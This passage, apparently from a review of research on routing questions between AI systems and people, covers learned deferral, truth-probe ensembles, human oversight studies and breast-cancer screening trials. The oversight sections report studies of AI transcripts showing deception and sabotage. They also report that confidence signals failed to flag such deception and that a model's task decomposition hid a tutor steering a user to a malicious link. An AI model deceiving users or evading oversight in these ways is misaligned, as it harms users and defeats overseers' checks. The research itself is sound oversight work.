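This would bring back a weakness that Pagliardini and colleagues acknowledge. If the two sets are easy to tell apart, the second model can learn which set an example belongs to and simply reverse the first model's answers on the set where it is trained to disagree. For example, if the archive's uncheckable claims were all longer than its checkable ones, a second probe could meet every training goal by matching the first on short claims and contradicting it on long ones, without tracking anything of interest.

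Unlike in ordinary training runs, the disagreement rate between two D-BAT models also does not estimate how often either is wrong, because the models were trained to disagree on unfamiliar questions. Their disagreement can still make an ensemble less confident about unfamiliar material. The researchers trained ensembles of four networks on five CIFAR-10 categories and tested them on CIFAR-100 photographs of other objects. Ordinary ensembles gave many of these photographs a confidence above 0.9, while D-BAT ensembles mostly stayed below 0.7. Accuracy on familiar photographs was about the same, at 92% for the ordinary ensembles and 91.2% for D-BAT. This is a form of the distance rejection described earlier, and it does not test whether disagreement identifies wrong answers to familiar questions.

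Canavan and colleagues tested whether combining many truth probes would help when some other feature stands out more than truth. They took up to 256 directions in the activations of Llama 3.1, either random ones or those along which paired yes and no statements varied most, and added up their scores in two ways.

One method combined directions by consensus, adding them one at a time and reversing any that agreed with the running total on half the examples or fewer. The other method used labels from an easy task, comparing the sizes of numbers, and gave more weight to directions that did well on it. A direction that ranked the easy statements correctly 90% of the time got about twenty times the weight of one that was correct 60% of the time.

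When the prompt asked whether political statements were accurate, every method except the ensembles of the most variable directions followed political leaning more closely than accuracy. Those ensembles failed a similar test on comments from a news site, where the prompt asked whether a comment was sexually explicit but their labels matched toxicity about as well as explicitness, or better. In another test, the researchers added a remark to mathematics problems saying that a professor favoured one of two solutions. Most methods lost more than ten percentage points of accuracy, while changes of punctuation or tense reduced accuracy much less.

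Consensus and equal probe weights both favour whatever most of the directions track. The easy labels help only if the directions that work well on numbers also work well on the harder claims.

Canavan and colleagues measured the accuracy of the combined scores but did not test whether conflict inside an ensemble marks the wrong answers. Their test on political value statements, described earlier, gives indirect evidence. If the directions had conflicted more on these statements than on mathematics problems, the ensembles' scores should have been closer to the middle, but they varied almost as much as on the mathematics problems. At least in Llama 3.1 70B, the combined scores did not show that the statements were neither true nor false.

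### Learned deferral with simulated experts

The experiments on learned deferral start from a known program and a known expert. They compare the extra-label loss and its successors with two rules that use confidence. The first is a plain threshold, and the second is the earlier method of comparing confidences, which trains the program and a model of the expert separately.

On the artificial two-group data described earlier, the best version of Mozannar and Sontag's method did better than comparing confidences. It came within 0.2 points of a rule that was given each question's group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The test was designed so that the expert followed the best possible rule for one group.

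They then simulated an expert on CIFAR-10 who recognised the first k of the ten categories perfectly and guessed on the others. Averaged over different values of k, learned deferral beat comparing confidences by 1.0 percentage point. It was also 1.9 points better than a program trained to send the expert every image from the categories they knew, because that program did not take its own confidence into account. On CIFAR-100, with an expert who was 94% accurate on the categories they knew, the average gain over comparing confidences was 1.6 points.

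The extra-label method had its largest advantage when training data were scarce. With 2,000 training photographs and an expert who knew five categories, it was right 70.1% of the time, versus 62.3% for comparing confidences. It also trains only one network, while comparing confidences requires two. The researchers deliberately weakened the classifier by using a smaller network and leaving out a standard training technique, which left more room for deferral to help. Alone, the classifier reached 90.5% accuracy, while a network of that family can reach 96.2%.

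A simulation on chest X-rays compared learned deferral with two confidence rules at equal coverage. One rule was a plain threshold on the model's confidence, and the other compared the model's confidence with the expert's. The simulated expert was always right when the X-ray showed a support device, such as a tube or pacemaker, and right 70% of the time otherwise. Learned deferral ranked sick patients above healthy ones more accurately than both rules at every level of coverage, and comparing confidences did better than the plain threshold. When the expert was 70% accurate on every X-ray, the two confidence rules performed the same, as Chow's rule predicts for an expert with a constant error rate.

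Simulated experts whose accuracy depends on one visible object are convenient for learned deferral because a network can easily detect the pattern in their strengths. A real radiologist's accuracy is unlikely to depend on one object in this way.

Deferral can also change how errors are distributed across groups. In a test on tweets, Mozannar and Sontag simulated an expert who was equally accurate on tweets in African-American English and on other tweets. The classifier alone wrongly flagged tweets in African-American English as hateful or offensive 22.6 percentage points more often than other tweets, while the expert's gap was 3 points. When the system chose between the classifier and the expert by comparing their confidences, the gap rose to 44.9 points, even though the system could defer any tweet to the expert.

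### Learned deferral with recorded human labels

CIFAR10H is closer to a real handover, because about fifty people labelled each of its 10,000 photographs. Mozannar and Sontag made an expert by drawing one label at random from those that people had given each photograph, which produced an expert who was right 95.2% of the time. The mistakes are therefore real human mistakes, though no single person made all of them. Learned deferral had the better accuracy, but it also asked for far more help:

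| System | System accuracy | Coverage | Accuracy on the photographs it answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned deferral | 96.29% | 51.7% | 99.2% |
| Comparing confidences | 95.09% | 79.5% | 96.1% |

Out of a thousand photographs, the learned system deferred about 483 and the confidence comparison about 205. Deferring those 278 more photographs prevented about 12 errors, or one for every 23 extra deferrals. If one deferral counts for more than about 0.043 of an error, the confidence comparison is the better system. A fair test of the scores themselves would compare them at the same coverage. The confidence comparison was no more accurate than sending every photograph to a person, although it sent only a fifth of them.

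Three years later, Mozannar and colleagues ran a wider comparison. It included a plain confidence threshold, the comparison of confidences, the 2020 loss, their new loss and three other learned methods. They repeated each run five times with different splits of the data. The source of the expert's answers varied:

| Dataset | Size | Source of the expert's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial data | varies | Simulation |
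| CIFAR-10 with an expert who knows K categories | 60,000 | Simulation |
| CIFAR10H photographs | 10,000 | People, separate from the true labels |
| ImageNet-16H, distorted photographs | 1,200 | People, separate from the true labels |
| COMPASS, predictions about defendants | 1,000 | People, separate from the true labels |
| Hate speech | 25,000 | One of the people whose labels set the true answer |
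| Chest X-rays | 4,000 | One of the people whose labels set the true answer |

On the artificial data, where the earlier methods failed, the new loss and the exact search got close to zero error. With the simulated expert on CIFAR-10, the new loss beat the second-best method by 0.8 percentage points on average and by 2.8 at most. On the datasets with human answers, the researchers describe it only as "competitive" with the best other method on each task. They also found that the program and the person together were often more accurate than either alone, which supports deferral in general but not any particular rule for choosing which questions to defer.

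The last two rows of the table can overstate the expert's accuracy when the true label is a consensus of several people that includes the expert's own answer. If three people guessed at random between two labels, and the majority answer counted as the truth, each of them would appear to be right 75% of the time. A deferral rule trained on such data would learn to defer to people who were guessing.

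Even the separate human answers come from people who labelled every question in a batch, without knowing that a program would keep the easy ones. Experiments with live raters are needed to test whether they would be as accurate if they received only the hard ones.

All these comparisons count errors against a list of correct answers, so they can't show which rule would do better on claims that nobody can settle. They also don't test what happens when experts' mistakes favour one candidate, as in the archive's problem, because the simulated experts guessed on what they didn't know. A closer test would give the system one probe that tracks truth and another that tracks popular opinion, and have it defer to people who hold the popular view. Researchers could build it from questions on common misconceptions, where the answers are known and many people's mistakes are predictable.

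## Experiments in which people answer the deferred questions

The human answers in the last section's datasets came from people who labelled photographs, X-rays and tweets in bulk. In three linked studies, researchers paid people to answer questions that someone overseeing an AI system might face, such as whether a chatbot's statement is accurate or whether an AI agent is hiding what it did. Rishub Jain was joint lead author of the 2025 study, done at Google DeepMind, and directed the two 2026 studies. The 2025 study found that people and a model together did better than either alone. The 2026 studies covered a much wider range of questions and found almost no gain from combining them.

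In these studies people did not know which questions a machine would have deferred. The researchers collected the answers first and then calculated what each deferral rule would have achieved. Separate experiments tested what changes when people learn that a machine has deferred.

### Three studies of people overseeing AI

Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, took 1,918 sentences from answers that Google's Gemini had given to users. Three trained fact-checkers judged whether each sentence was accurate, and their majority verdict counted as the truth. A version of Gemini trained for fact-checking broke each sentence into claims, searched the web, selected quotations and gave its own verdict, which was right 87.7% of the time. People recruited through Prolific, a website that finds paid participants for studies, were right 75.1% of the time individually and 80.6%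 when the majority decided. (An appendix gives 84.7% for the majority.)

To measure the model's confidence, the researchers ran it 50 times on each sentence and discarded badly formatted outputs, which left about 33 on average. They took the most common verdict as the model's answer and the share of the remaining outputs with that verdict as its confidence. If 20 of 33 verdicts were "accurate" and 13 were "inaccurate", the confidence was 0.61. This resembles the voting in Black and colleagues' ensembles, except that all the votes came from one trained model.

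The rule deferred every sentence with a confidence of 0.62 or less, 280 sentences in all, or 15% of the total. On these, the model was right 60.5% of the time and the raters' majority verdict 71.3%. Using the majority verdict there and the model's everywhere else gave 89.3% accuracy. The 280 deferrals removed about 30 errors, or one for every nine deferrals, and each deferral took ratings from five or six people. The researchers chose the threshold on the same sentences they used to score it, which probably inflates the accuracy slightly. But the combination beat the model alone at a range of thresholds, and a later round of ratings on the same sentences gave 90.3% accuracy at the 0.62 threshold.

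Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, tried the approach on 1,886 questions from nine sources, including facts to look up, long stories, logic puzzles, graduate-level science and transcripts in which an AI assistant might be deceiving someone. GPT-5-mini, a small model from OpenAI, answered each question 20 times, and 420 people supplied three to five answers per question. The researchers dropped one source on which the model was almost always right, set their thresholds on 40% of the remaining questions and tested them on the other 952. The best rule raised accuracy from 68.9% to 69.3%, a gain of about four questions. They estimated that the study had only about a 5% chance of detecting an effect that small.

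Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, collected 35,613 judgements from 416 people on 3,957 questions. They used only datasets on which models still made many mistakes. The tasks included deciding whether a household robot should refuse an instruction, whether an AI's report was deceptive and which statements about a culture were true. The models were Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. The researchers tried 260 set-ups, each combining a dataset, a confidence measure, a calibration method and a pairing of people with a model. Even when they picked the best rule for each set-up after seeing the test results, accuracy averaged 0.3 points below that of the people or the model alone, whichever was more accurate.

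| | Fact-checks, 2025 | Mixed questions, May 2026 | Safety questions, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions scored | 1,918 | 952 | 3,957 |
| Model alone | 87.7% | 68.9% | 65.3% (Sonnet) |
| Majority of raters, unaided | 80.6% | 49.9% | 62.5% |
| Correctable share | not reported | 8.9% | 12.7% |
| Perfect routing | not reported | 77.8% | 78.0% |
| Best rule's gain over the model | 1.6 points | 0.4 points | 0.9 points, on 3,163 held-out questions |

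### How much people could correct

The correctable share is the share of questions that the machine gets wrong and the person gets right. A perfect rule would pick the right answer whenever either had it, so its accuracy would be the machine's accuracy plus the correctable share. For Sonnet that is 65.3% plus 12.7%, or 78.0%. Shi and colleagues also show that the most a rule can gain over the better single source is either the correctable share or the share of questions that the person gets wrong and the machine gets right, whichever is smaller. The second share was 15.5% for Sonnet.

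A low correctable share therefore limits the gain from any rule. GPT-5-mini was 19 points more accurate than the raters, who had no special training in science or logic, and they also got most of the questions it missed wrong. If the fact-checking rule had captured every possible correction among Xu and colleagues' questions, it would have added 8.9 points. It added 0.4, so the small correctable share explains only part of why the gain was so small.

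Pairing a model with people still worked better than pairing it with another model. Gemini was slightly more accurate than the raters overall, but the raters corrected more of Sonnet's errors than Gemini did on seven of the eight datasets. The correlation between errors was 0.41 between people and models and 0.60 between Sonnet and Gemini, where 1 means two sources always fail on the same questions and 0 means their errors are unrelated. On the held-out questions, perfect routing between the two models would have reached 74.9% accuracy, against 78.1% for Gemini with people and 79.1% for Sonnet with people. An archive that replaced a fact-checker with a second model would therefore lose some corrections, even if the model were more accurate than the fact-checker.

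Some of the corrections followed clear patterns. Among robot instructions that spelled out the objects and actions, people refused 48 unsafe ones that Sonnet accepted, while Sonnet refused only two unsafe ones that people accepted. Sonnet was better at recognising safe instructions. It accepted 15 that people refused, while people accepted one that Sonnet refused. In an AI trading agent's reports to its manager, people recognised 31 honest reports that Sonnet had called deceptive and made the opposite mistake on only two.

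But part of any measured correctable share is luck. Suppose two people answer yes/no questions by tossing coins. Each is right half the time, and on a quarter of the questions the first is wrong and the second is right. Choosing the right person whenever either is right would give 75% accuracy, but no rule could get above 50%, because nothing about a question predicts who will be right. About a fifth of the questions in the largest study asked which of two chatbot replies a user had preferred. On the held-out questions of this kind, Sonnet was right 53.4% of the time and people 46.1%, both close to guessing, yet the correctable share was 17%. Much of that share may be impossible for any rule to capture.

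### Finding the questions worth handing over

A rule that hands questions to people makes the system more accurate only if, on those questions, people are right and the machine is wrong more often than the reverse.

On Xu and colleagues' test questions, people alone were right on 8.9% of questions and the model alone on about 28%. People were therefore right in only about a quarter of the cases where just one side was right. That share rose to 46% on the 122 test questions where the model was least confident. On those questions, the majority of the raters was right on 43, the model on 46, and at least one of the two on 65. Deferring all 122 would still have lowered accuracy, because it would have corrected 19 errors and lost 22 right answers.

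In a later round of the fact-checking study, single raters working without help were right on 61.5% of the deferred sentences that the model had got wrong. In every hundred deferred sentences, they corrected about 24 of the model's errors and changed about 17 right answers to wrong ones, so they were right in 58% of the cases where either they or the model, but not both, had the right answer. The model was much less accurate on sentences that split its votes than on the rest, while people's accuracy fell by less. By contrast, GPT-5-mini's low confidence mostly marked questions that were hard for everyone. Chow's rule treats these two situations alike, but learning to defer does not.

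The kind of question probably explains much of the difference. A person with a search engine can check a fact, but cannot easily work out a problem in graduate-level chemistry. On the fact-finding questions in Xu and colleagues' test, adding people raised accuracy from 86.7% to 88.3%, about the same gain as in the fact-checking study, although it came from only three questions. On a similar set of 240 questions, Shi and colleagues raised Sonnet's accuracy from 81.2% to 86.2% by adding people. Adding people to the more accurate Gemini, which scored 89.2% alone on the same questions, brought no reliable improvement.

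Mixing kinds of question also makes a threshold harder to set. In the fact-checking study, all the questions were of the same type, so a vote share of 0.6 meant roughly the same thing each time. In the largest study, calibrating the confidence scores on all the datasets together reduced the average gap between confidence and accuracy to 0.04 to 0.09 overall, but the gap within a single dataset was still 0.14 to 0.18. A rule fitted to the mixture can distinguish harder datasets from easier ones without identifying which questions within each dataset to hand over.

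Some rules deferred few or no questions. One fitted rule always chose Gemini's answer and so missed all 418 corrections that people could have made on the held-out questions. A threshold on Gemini's confidence deferred 54 of the 3,163 questions to people and captured 15 corrections. A simpler rule followed either Gemini or the people, whichever gave answers that agreed more with one another. It captured 86 corrections but also replaced more of Gemini's right answers with wrong ones.

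### Agreement compared with stated confidence and probes

Xu and colleagues compared agreement between repeated answers with stated confidence, a number that the model gave with each answer. After calibration, stated confidence predicted correctness with an average squared error of 0.174, compared with 0.191 for agreement, though the agreement figure covers only the multiple-choice questions. On 191 questions where the model was unsure, stated confidence ranked a randomly chosen right answer above a randomly chosen wrong one 79% of the time, compared with about 69% to 73% for measures of agreement. Xu and colleagues therefore used stated confidence for their rules.

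Neither signal worked on deception. Across 306 transcripts in which an AI might be misleading a user or sabotaging a task, no measure of confidence ranked right answers above wrong ones more than about 52% of the time. The researchers could measure agreement on only 30 of the transcripts, because the others lacked the repeated answers this requires. On the sabotage transcripts, the model was right about 59% of the time while its confidence stayed high. Recalibration could not help, because it keeps the scores in the same order, and that order was no use for telling right answers from wrong ones.

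Agreement among a model's repeated answers is a poor signal for deferral when the model makes the same mistake every time. In the largest study, each model answered five times, and one rule kept the model's answer in a tie. On unsafe robot instructions, unanimous wrong answers from Sonnet blocked 39 corrections by people, and those from Gemini blocked 18. Even in the fact-checking study, where the vote share worked well, about 125 of the model's 236 errors were on sentences that the rule did not defer.

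The researchers also used a language model as a router. It read each question and followed written instructions about what people tend to do well. On the three datasets about unsafe actions and deception, this router and the agreement rule both missed the same 59% of available corrections. On the other five datasets, they both missed only 3% or 4%. Better use of either signal would therefore still miss most of the safety corrections.

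Signals from inside a model might fill this gap, and Shi and colleagues tried several on Qwen 3.5 9B, a small open model:

- A linear probe read the activations at the end of a completed answer and predicted whether the answer was right.
- A fine-tuned copy of the model made the same prediction after reading the question, the reasoning and the answer.
- Another method sampled many slightly different versions of a fine-tuned model's weights and averaged their predictions, much like an ensemble.
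- A question-only probe read the activations before the model answered and predicted whether a person or the model would do better.

None of the methods consistently beat the better single source across the datasets. Methods that captured more corrections usually also accepted more of people's mistakes. On unsafe robot instructions, for example, the fine-tuned copy captured 59 of 63 available corrections, while the averaging method captured 30. On safe instructions, the fine-tuned copy caused 16 unnecessary refusals and the averaging method caused seven.

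The question-only probe is the closest to the learned deferral rules of the earlier theory, since it was trained to predict the difference between the person's success and the model's. It sent 96% of questions to people. Compared with always asking people, it kept 36 correct model answers that people would have gotten wrong and missed 23 model errors that people would have corrected, a net gain of 13 correct answers over about 3,100 questions. It was trained on only 794 questions, which is few for estimating how people's strengths vary across eight kinds of task.

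There is some evidence that a model can be trained to find errors that agreement among its answers misses. On the sabotage transcripts from Xu and colleagues' study, Qwen gave five identical answers to 62% of the questions. Ranking answers by agreement put a right answer above a wrong one 56% of the time, and a copy of Qwen fine-tuned on a few hundred answers ranked them correctly 67% of the time. The researchers estimated that 90% was possible, but their method couldn't be used in a real system because it requires knowing whether the model's other answers to the same question were right.

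### Showing people the machine's work

A system might raise the correctable share by helping people with the questions it defers. Jain and colleagues tested nine forms of help, each with a separate group of raters who rated only sentences with a vote share of 0.75 or lower. Some groups saw the model's search results, some also saw the quotations it had selected, and others saw its reasoning, its verdict or its confidence.

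On the 280 deferred sentences, the only help that clearly beat working alone was showing raters search results and selected quotations without the model's reasoning or verdict. Raters given this help were right 73.3% of the time, compared with 67.3% for unaided raters. It raised accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3% when the model's hidden verdict was right. When the verdict was wrong, accuracy was 64.0% with the help and 61.5% without. Raters who saw the quotations, reasoning and verdict were right 86% of the time when the model was right, the best result of any group, but did significantly worse than unaided raters when it was wrong, so their overall accuracy was roughly the same as that of unaided raters.

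The researchers then collected more ratings with quotations and used the majority's answer for each sentence. The majority was right on 84.5% of the deferred sentences, and the combined system reached 91.3% accuracy, two points higher than with unaided raters. Practice may explain part of this gain, since raters from the earlier rounds could take part again. In a later round, unaided raters had improved from 75.1% to 82.7% over the whole set of sentences. The combined system then reached 90.3% with unaided raters and 90.5% with raters who saw quotations. Showing raters everything, including the verdict and confidence, lowered their accuracy on the deferred sentences from 74.1% to 70.0%.

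Offering a bonus for accuracy did not stop raters from relying too much on the model. The researchers offered some raters a bonus equal to their hourly pay if they reached 80% accuracy. Unaided raters offered the bonus were more accurate on sentences the model had got wrong (67.1% against 61.4%), but not significantly more accurate overall. Raters who saw the model's reasoning and verdict still followed its mistakes.

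The 2026 studies gave people the model's answers in other forms, and the results were worse for oversight. Xu and colleagues showed raters GPT-5-mini's two most likely answers with a short explanation of each. This raised individual accuracy from 28.4% to 38.3% on the questions where the model was least confident. Most of the improvement came on questions the model had got right, where accuracy rose by 17.4 points. Accuracy rose by 5.3 points on those it had got wrong, an increase that could be chance. Raters adopted a suggested answer 77% of the time when the model was right and 61% of the time when it was wrong.

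Shi and colleagues showed raters up to three candidate answers from Sonnet in random order, without saying which one the model preferred. On questions Sonnet had got wrong, the raters' majority answer was right 36.7% of the time without the candidates and 20.6% with them. Overall accuracy fell only from 62.5% to 61.7%, because raters shown the candidates did better on the questions Sonnet had got right. Since Sonnet was wrong on 34.7% of all questions, the correctable share, which is the most that a perfect router could correct, fell from 12.7% to about 7.1%. The researchers could not establish that they had assigned raters to the conditions at random, so differences between the groups may account for some of the drop.

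When Sonnet's first choice was wrong but another candidate was right, raters who chose from the list picked the right one only 11% of the time on the deception questions and 16% of the time on the questions about chatbot replies. Raters saw the candidates in random order and without Sonnet's confidence, so they were not simply copying the top item. The explanations may have made the wrong answer more persuasive.

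Dividing the work did not preserve people's independence either. In one method, Gemini broke a question into smaller ones, answered the ones it was confident about and left the rest to the rater. On the questions about cultures, it answered 96% of the smaller questions, so people mostly reviewed its work. Accuracy on questions that Gemini had got wrong fell from 36.2% to 21.8%. In Xu and colleagues' version, GPT-5-mini divided one conversation, in which an AI tutor was steering someone towards a malicious link, into ten questions about gardening, none of which was about whether the tutor was behaving suspiciously. With this kind of help, the system gave the wrong answer on all 17 deception transcripts in the test.

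When the help shows raters the machine's verdict, their answers depend more on that verdict and less on the truth, much like those of the checker in the earlier analysis who repeats one candidate's view. The quotations in the fact-checking study worked better, probably because they gave people something to check and left the conclusion to them.

### Telling people that the machine deferred

A person may answer a question differently after learning that a machine has deferred it, even if the machine offers no help. Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* by asking people whether photographs from motion-triggered cameras in the Serengeti contained an animal, which can be hard to tell when the animal is distant or camouflaged.

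Their system used an ensemble of models that gave each photograph a score between 0 and 1. It deferred photographs whose score fell in a middle range, chosen using past volunteers' answers to maximize combined accuracy while deferring about 1% of cases. In these past data, the ensemble was right 97.2% of the time and individual volunteers 96.1%. A perfect choice between them would have been right 99.4% of the time. The calculation assumed that people would answer deferred photographs as the volunteers had when no machine was involved.

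To test that assumption, the researchers showed each participant 80 deferred photographs, 20 under each of four conditions. In one condition the participant saw only the photograph. In the others, a message gave the ensemble's prediction, the fact that it had deferred, or both. The photographs were a balanced sample in which the ensemble's prediction was wrong half the time, so a participant who always followed the predictions would have done no better than chance.

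The messages significantly changed people's accuracy, and the prediction and the notice of deferral had separate effects. People did best when they were told that the system had deferred but did not see its prediction. Bondi and colleagues suggest that showing a model's prediction may do harm when a case is ambiguous. They also cite psychological research showing that people can give a task more attention when it requires more. A notice of deferral may signal that a photograph needs a closer look, although the experiment did not measure attention directly.

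In a 2023 study by Patrick Hemmer and colleagues, people performed better and were more satisfied when an AI delegated work to them, whether or not they knew about the delegation, according to the 2025 review *Adaptive Human-Agent Teaming*. This is compatible with the Serengeti experiment, which compared different messages for photographs that the system had already deferred. Delegation may help by sending people suitable cases, while the wording of the message affects how well they handle each one.

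*Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) describes an experiment in which an AI gave clinicians predictions about several conditions at once and withheld some of them. Withholding predictions partly protected treatment decisions from the AI's mistakes, but it also led clinicians to miss more conditions and undertreat patients compared with working without AI. This happened even though the researchers had required participants to confirm they understood that a withheld prediction did not indicate whether a condition was present. Clinicians who had used AI before did not show this harm, so experience with such systems may matter more than a single explanation.

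Rules that learn when to defer usually estimate the expert's accuracy from answers that people gave on their own. If a message, a displayed prediction or a few weeks of practice changes how people answer, the estimate no longer describes the people who receive the questions. The archive would therefore need to collect its checkers' answers in the conditions in which they will later work. It could randomly choose some disputed claims to carry a note saying only that the program has deferred, leave the others without a note, and compare the checkers' accuracy on the claims that a court file or laboratory result later settles.

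## Clinical studies that route cases between machines and doctors

Researchers have studied how to divide cases between machines and doctors on hundreds of thousands of patients, mostly in breast-cancer screening. The doctors in the largest studies were doing their ordinary work, unlike the raters in the oversight studies, and a biopsy or later diagnosis often showed whether they were right. But in most of the systems, a doctor still decides every case, and the machine's score changes only how much attention the case gets.

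### Where a machine score enters screening

Many European programmes have two radiologists read every mammogram, an X-ray of the breast. In Germany the two work independently, and if either finds the images suspicious, they review the case with a head radiologist at a consensus conference. If the images still look suspicious, the programme recalls the woman for more tests, such as ultrasound and sometimes a biopsy. In Britain the second reader can see the first reader's opinion, and a third may settle disagreements. In the United States, one radiologist usually reads each mammogram.

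AI systems in breast cancer screening give each examination a risk score. Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, list systems that use this score to replace one of the two readers, clear low-scoring examinations without a reader, send high-scoring ones to a consensus meeting, or recall the highest-scoring women automatically. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes another design, from the ScreenTrustCAD study. The radiologists did not see the machine's results, but examinations that scored above a set level went to the consensus conference even if neither radiologist had selected them.

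The machine decides alone only when it clears or recalls a woman without a human reader. If doctors decide every case, the programme has zero coverage, however much work the score saves them. Such a programme uses the score to allocate doctors' effort, whereas the theory of Chow and his successors describes a machine that either answers or abstains.

### CoDoC: learning from past cases when to trust the machine

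CoDoC, a system from Google and DeepMind, abstains in the theory's sense. In *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis*, Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues (2022) left existing diagnostic models unchanged and added a small second model that receives only the diagnostic model's score. This second model either accepts the machine's diagnosis or defers to the doctors. Training it required the score, the doctor's opinion and the true diagnosis for each past case. According to Dvijotham and Cemgil (2023), in *Developing reliable AI tools for healthcare*, it accepts the diagnosis when the score is very low or very high and defers in between.

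The rule is a form of learning to defer that weights missed cancers and false alarms separately. It maximises λ × sensitivity + (1 − λ) × specificity, where sensitivity is the share of cancers found, specificity is the share of healthy women cleared, and λ is a number between 0 and 1 that the designer chooses. Suppose the machine would recall every woman in a narrow band of scores that contains 2% of the women with cancer and 1% of the healthy women. If doctors would miss 20% of those cancers and clear 90% of those healthy women, deferring the band lowers sensitivity by 0.4 percentage points and raises specificity by 0.9. At λ = 0.5, the weighted gain is 0.45 and the weighted loss is 0.2, so the system should defer. At λ = 0.7, the gain is 0.27 and the loss is 0.28, so the machine should decide.

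Cancers are rare in screening, so many different deferral zones may fit the past cases equally well. CoDoC chooses among them by smoothing the distribution of scores before comparing the machine with the doctors. This performed almost the same as a plain search for cutoffs on large datasets, but better when there were fewer than about a thousand past cases.

The main test used mammograms from 25,856 women at two English screening centres, 414 of whom had a biopsy-confirmed cancer within 39 months.

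| System | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Two readers with arbitration | 67.6% | 96.1% |
| Machine alone | 64.9% | 93.9% |
| CoDoC, deferring to two readers, set to reduce false alarms | 68.3% | 96.9% |
| CoDoC, deferring to two readers, set to find more cancers | 71.0% | 95.1% |
| CoDoC, deferring to one reader, set to reduce false alarms | 64.4% | 96.5% |

When CoDoC deferred cases to two readers, the number of readings per case fell from 2.1 to 0.7. If the deferred cases took the usual 2.1 readings each, the machine decided about two-thirds of all cases alone. Dvijotham and colleagues reported a 25% fall in false alarms, though the specificities in the table imply about 20%. When CoDoC deferred to one reader, it needed 0.15 readings per case but found fewer cancers than double reading.

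All of this routing was simulated on historical records. As in most deferral benchmarks, the doctors had read every mammogram without knowing that a machine might handle the easy ones. Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025) point out another limitation of retrospective data in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*. When only the machine would have flagged a woman, nobody recalled her, so her true condition at the time is uncertain. The 39 months of follow-up reduce this uncertainty, but a cancer that appears in the third year may not have been visible on the original images.

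### MASAI: one reader or two

The MASAI trial (short for Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) tested a machine score in working clinics. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women at four sites in southwest Sweden either to ordinary double reading or to reading with Transpara, a commercial system that scored each examination from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the examinations with scores up to 9, and two read those with a score of 10. The radiologists could see the score, and for scores of 8 and above they could turn on marks around suspicious areas after a first look.

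*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reports that radiologists found 338 cancers among 53,043 women with the AI system (6.4 per thousand) and 262 among 52,872 without it (5.0 per thousand). False alarms were almost equal, at 772 with the system and 765 without. Only 7.2% of the examinations in the AI group received a score of 10, so that group needed 61,248 readings, 44.2% fewer than the 109,692 in the other group.

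The machine never decided alone. Even for the examinations it ranked in the riskiest 1%, which radiologists had instructions to recall unless the finding was an obvious false alarm, they recalled only 38.9%. Its coverage was zero, and the saving came from dropping the second reader where cancer was unlikely. Lång and colleagues give the cancers found at each score among the first 39,996 women in the AI group, 306 of whom received no score:

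| Risk score | Examinations | Cancers found | Examinations per cancer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | 30,464 | 6 | about 5,000 |
| 8–9 | 6,351 | 30 | about 210 |
| 10 | 2,875 | 208 | about 14 |

These figures also allow an estimate of how much reading real abstention might have saved. Letting the machine clear every examination with a score of 7 or lower would have cut radiologists' readings by about two-thirds but missed six of the 244 cancers. By Chow's rule, a person should read these examinations if missing a cancer is worse than doing about 5,000 readings, which would take 100 hours at the 50 readings an hour that Lång and colleagues assume. Because this estimate rests on only six cancers, the true number of readings per cancer could be less than half or more than double 5,000.

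The radiologists also had information that the score did not reflect. Of the 440 women they recalled with scores of 9 or lower, 114 had reported symptoms such as a lump. A machine that cleared women from the images alone would need another way to catch these cases.

A cancer that screening misses may appear before the next appointment. These interval cancers tend to be more aggressive. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity*, counted 1.55 per thousand women over two years in the AI group and 1.76 in the other group. The ratio was 0.88, with an uncertainty range from 0.65 to 1.18. This ruled out an increase of more than 20%, as the researchers had set out to do, but the difference is too uncertain to show that the system reduces interval cancers.

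Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports 82 interval cancers in the AI group and 93 in the other group. Counting these, screening found 338 of the 420 known cancers in the AI group, a sensitivity of 80.5%, and 262 of 355 in the other group, a sensitivity of 73.8%. Since the researchers formed the groups at random, both should have had about the same number of cancers at the start. The 65 extra in the AI group may include cancers that the next screening round would find in the other group, cancers that would never have caused harm, and some that are there by chance. Finding a harmless cancer raises the measured sensitivity, although it may not benefit the woman. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, notes that no MASAI analysis measured such overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer.

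### PRAIM: doctors who chose when to use the system

The German study, PRAIM, observed routine use without assigning anyone at random. It covered 461,818 women, 119 radiologists and 12 screening sites between July 2021 and February 2023. The software tagged about 57% of examinations as normal. For the most suspicious 1.5%, a "safety net" gave an alert and marked the suspicious area, but only if a radiologist had first judged the images unsuspicious. The software made no prediction about the rest.

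Radiologists made the final decision on every examination, although the system resembles a rule with two thresholds that defers the cases between them. The safety net is closer to a disagreement signal, because it appears only when the radiologist and the machine reach opposite conclusions. Radiologists saw 2,233 alerts and changed their assessment after 1,077 of them, which led to 204 cancer diagnoses. That is one cancer for every 11 alerts, compared with one for every 155 women in the AI group.

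Radiologists could choose for each examination whether to use the AI viewer or their usual software. Eisemann and colleagues put an examination in the AI group if at least one of its two readers used the AI viewer. They learned during the study that some radiologists used the AI viewer for examinations tagged normal and switched to their usual software for the others, partly because it had better tools for difficult images. This left more cancers in the comparison group. The unadjusted detection rates were 6.4 per thousand in the AI group and 6.0 in the comparison group.

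To correct for this, the researchers gave the most weight to examinations that were about equally likely to end up in either group, given the readers and the tag. The adjusted rates were 6.7 and 5.7, a difference of 17.6% with an uncertainty range of 5.7% to 30.8%, and recalls were slightly lower with the system. In the same analysis of a placebo, where there should have been no difference, they found one of only 0.8%. The correction appears to work, but most of the measured gain depends on it, unlike in MASAI.

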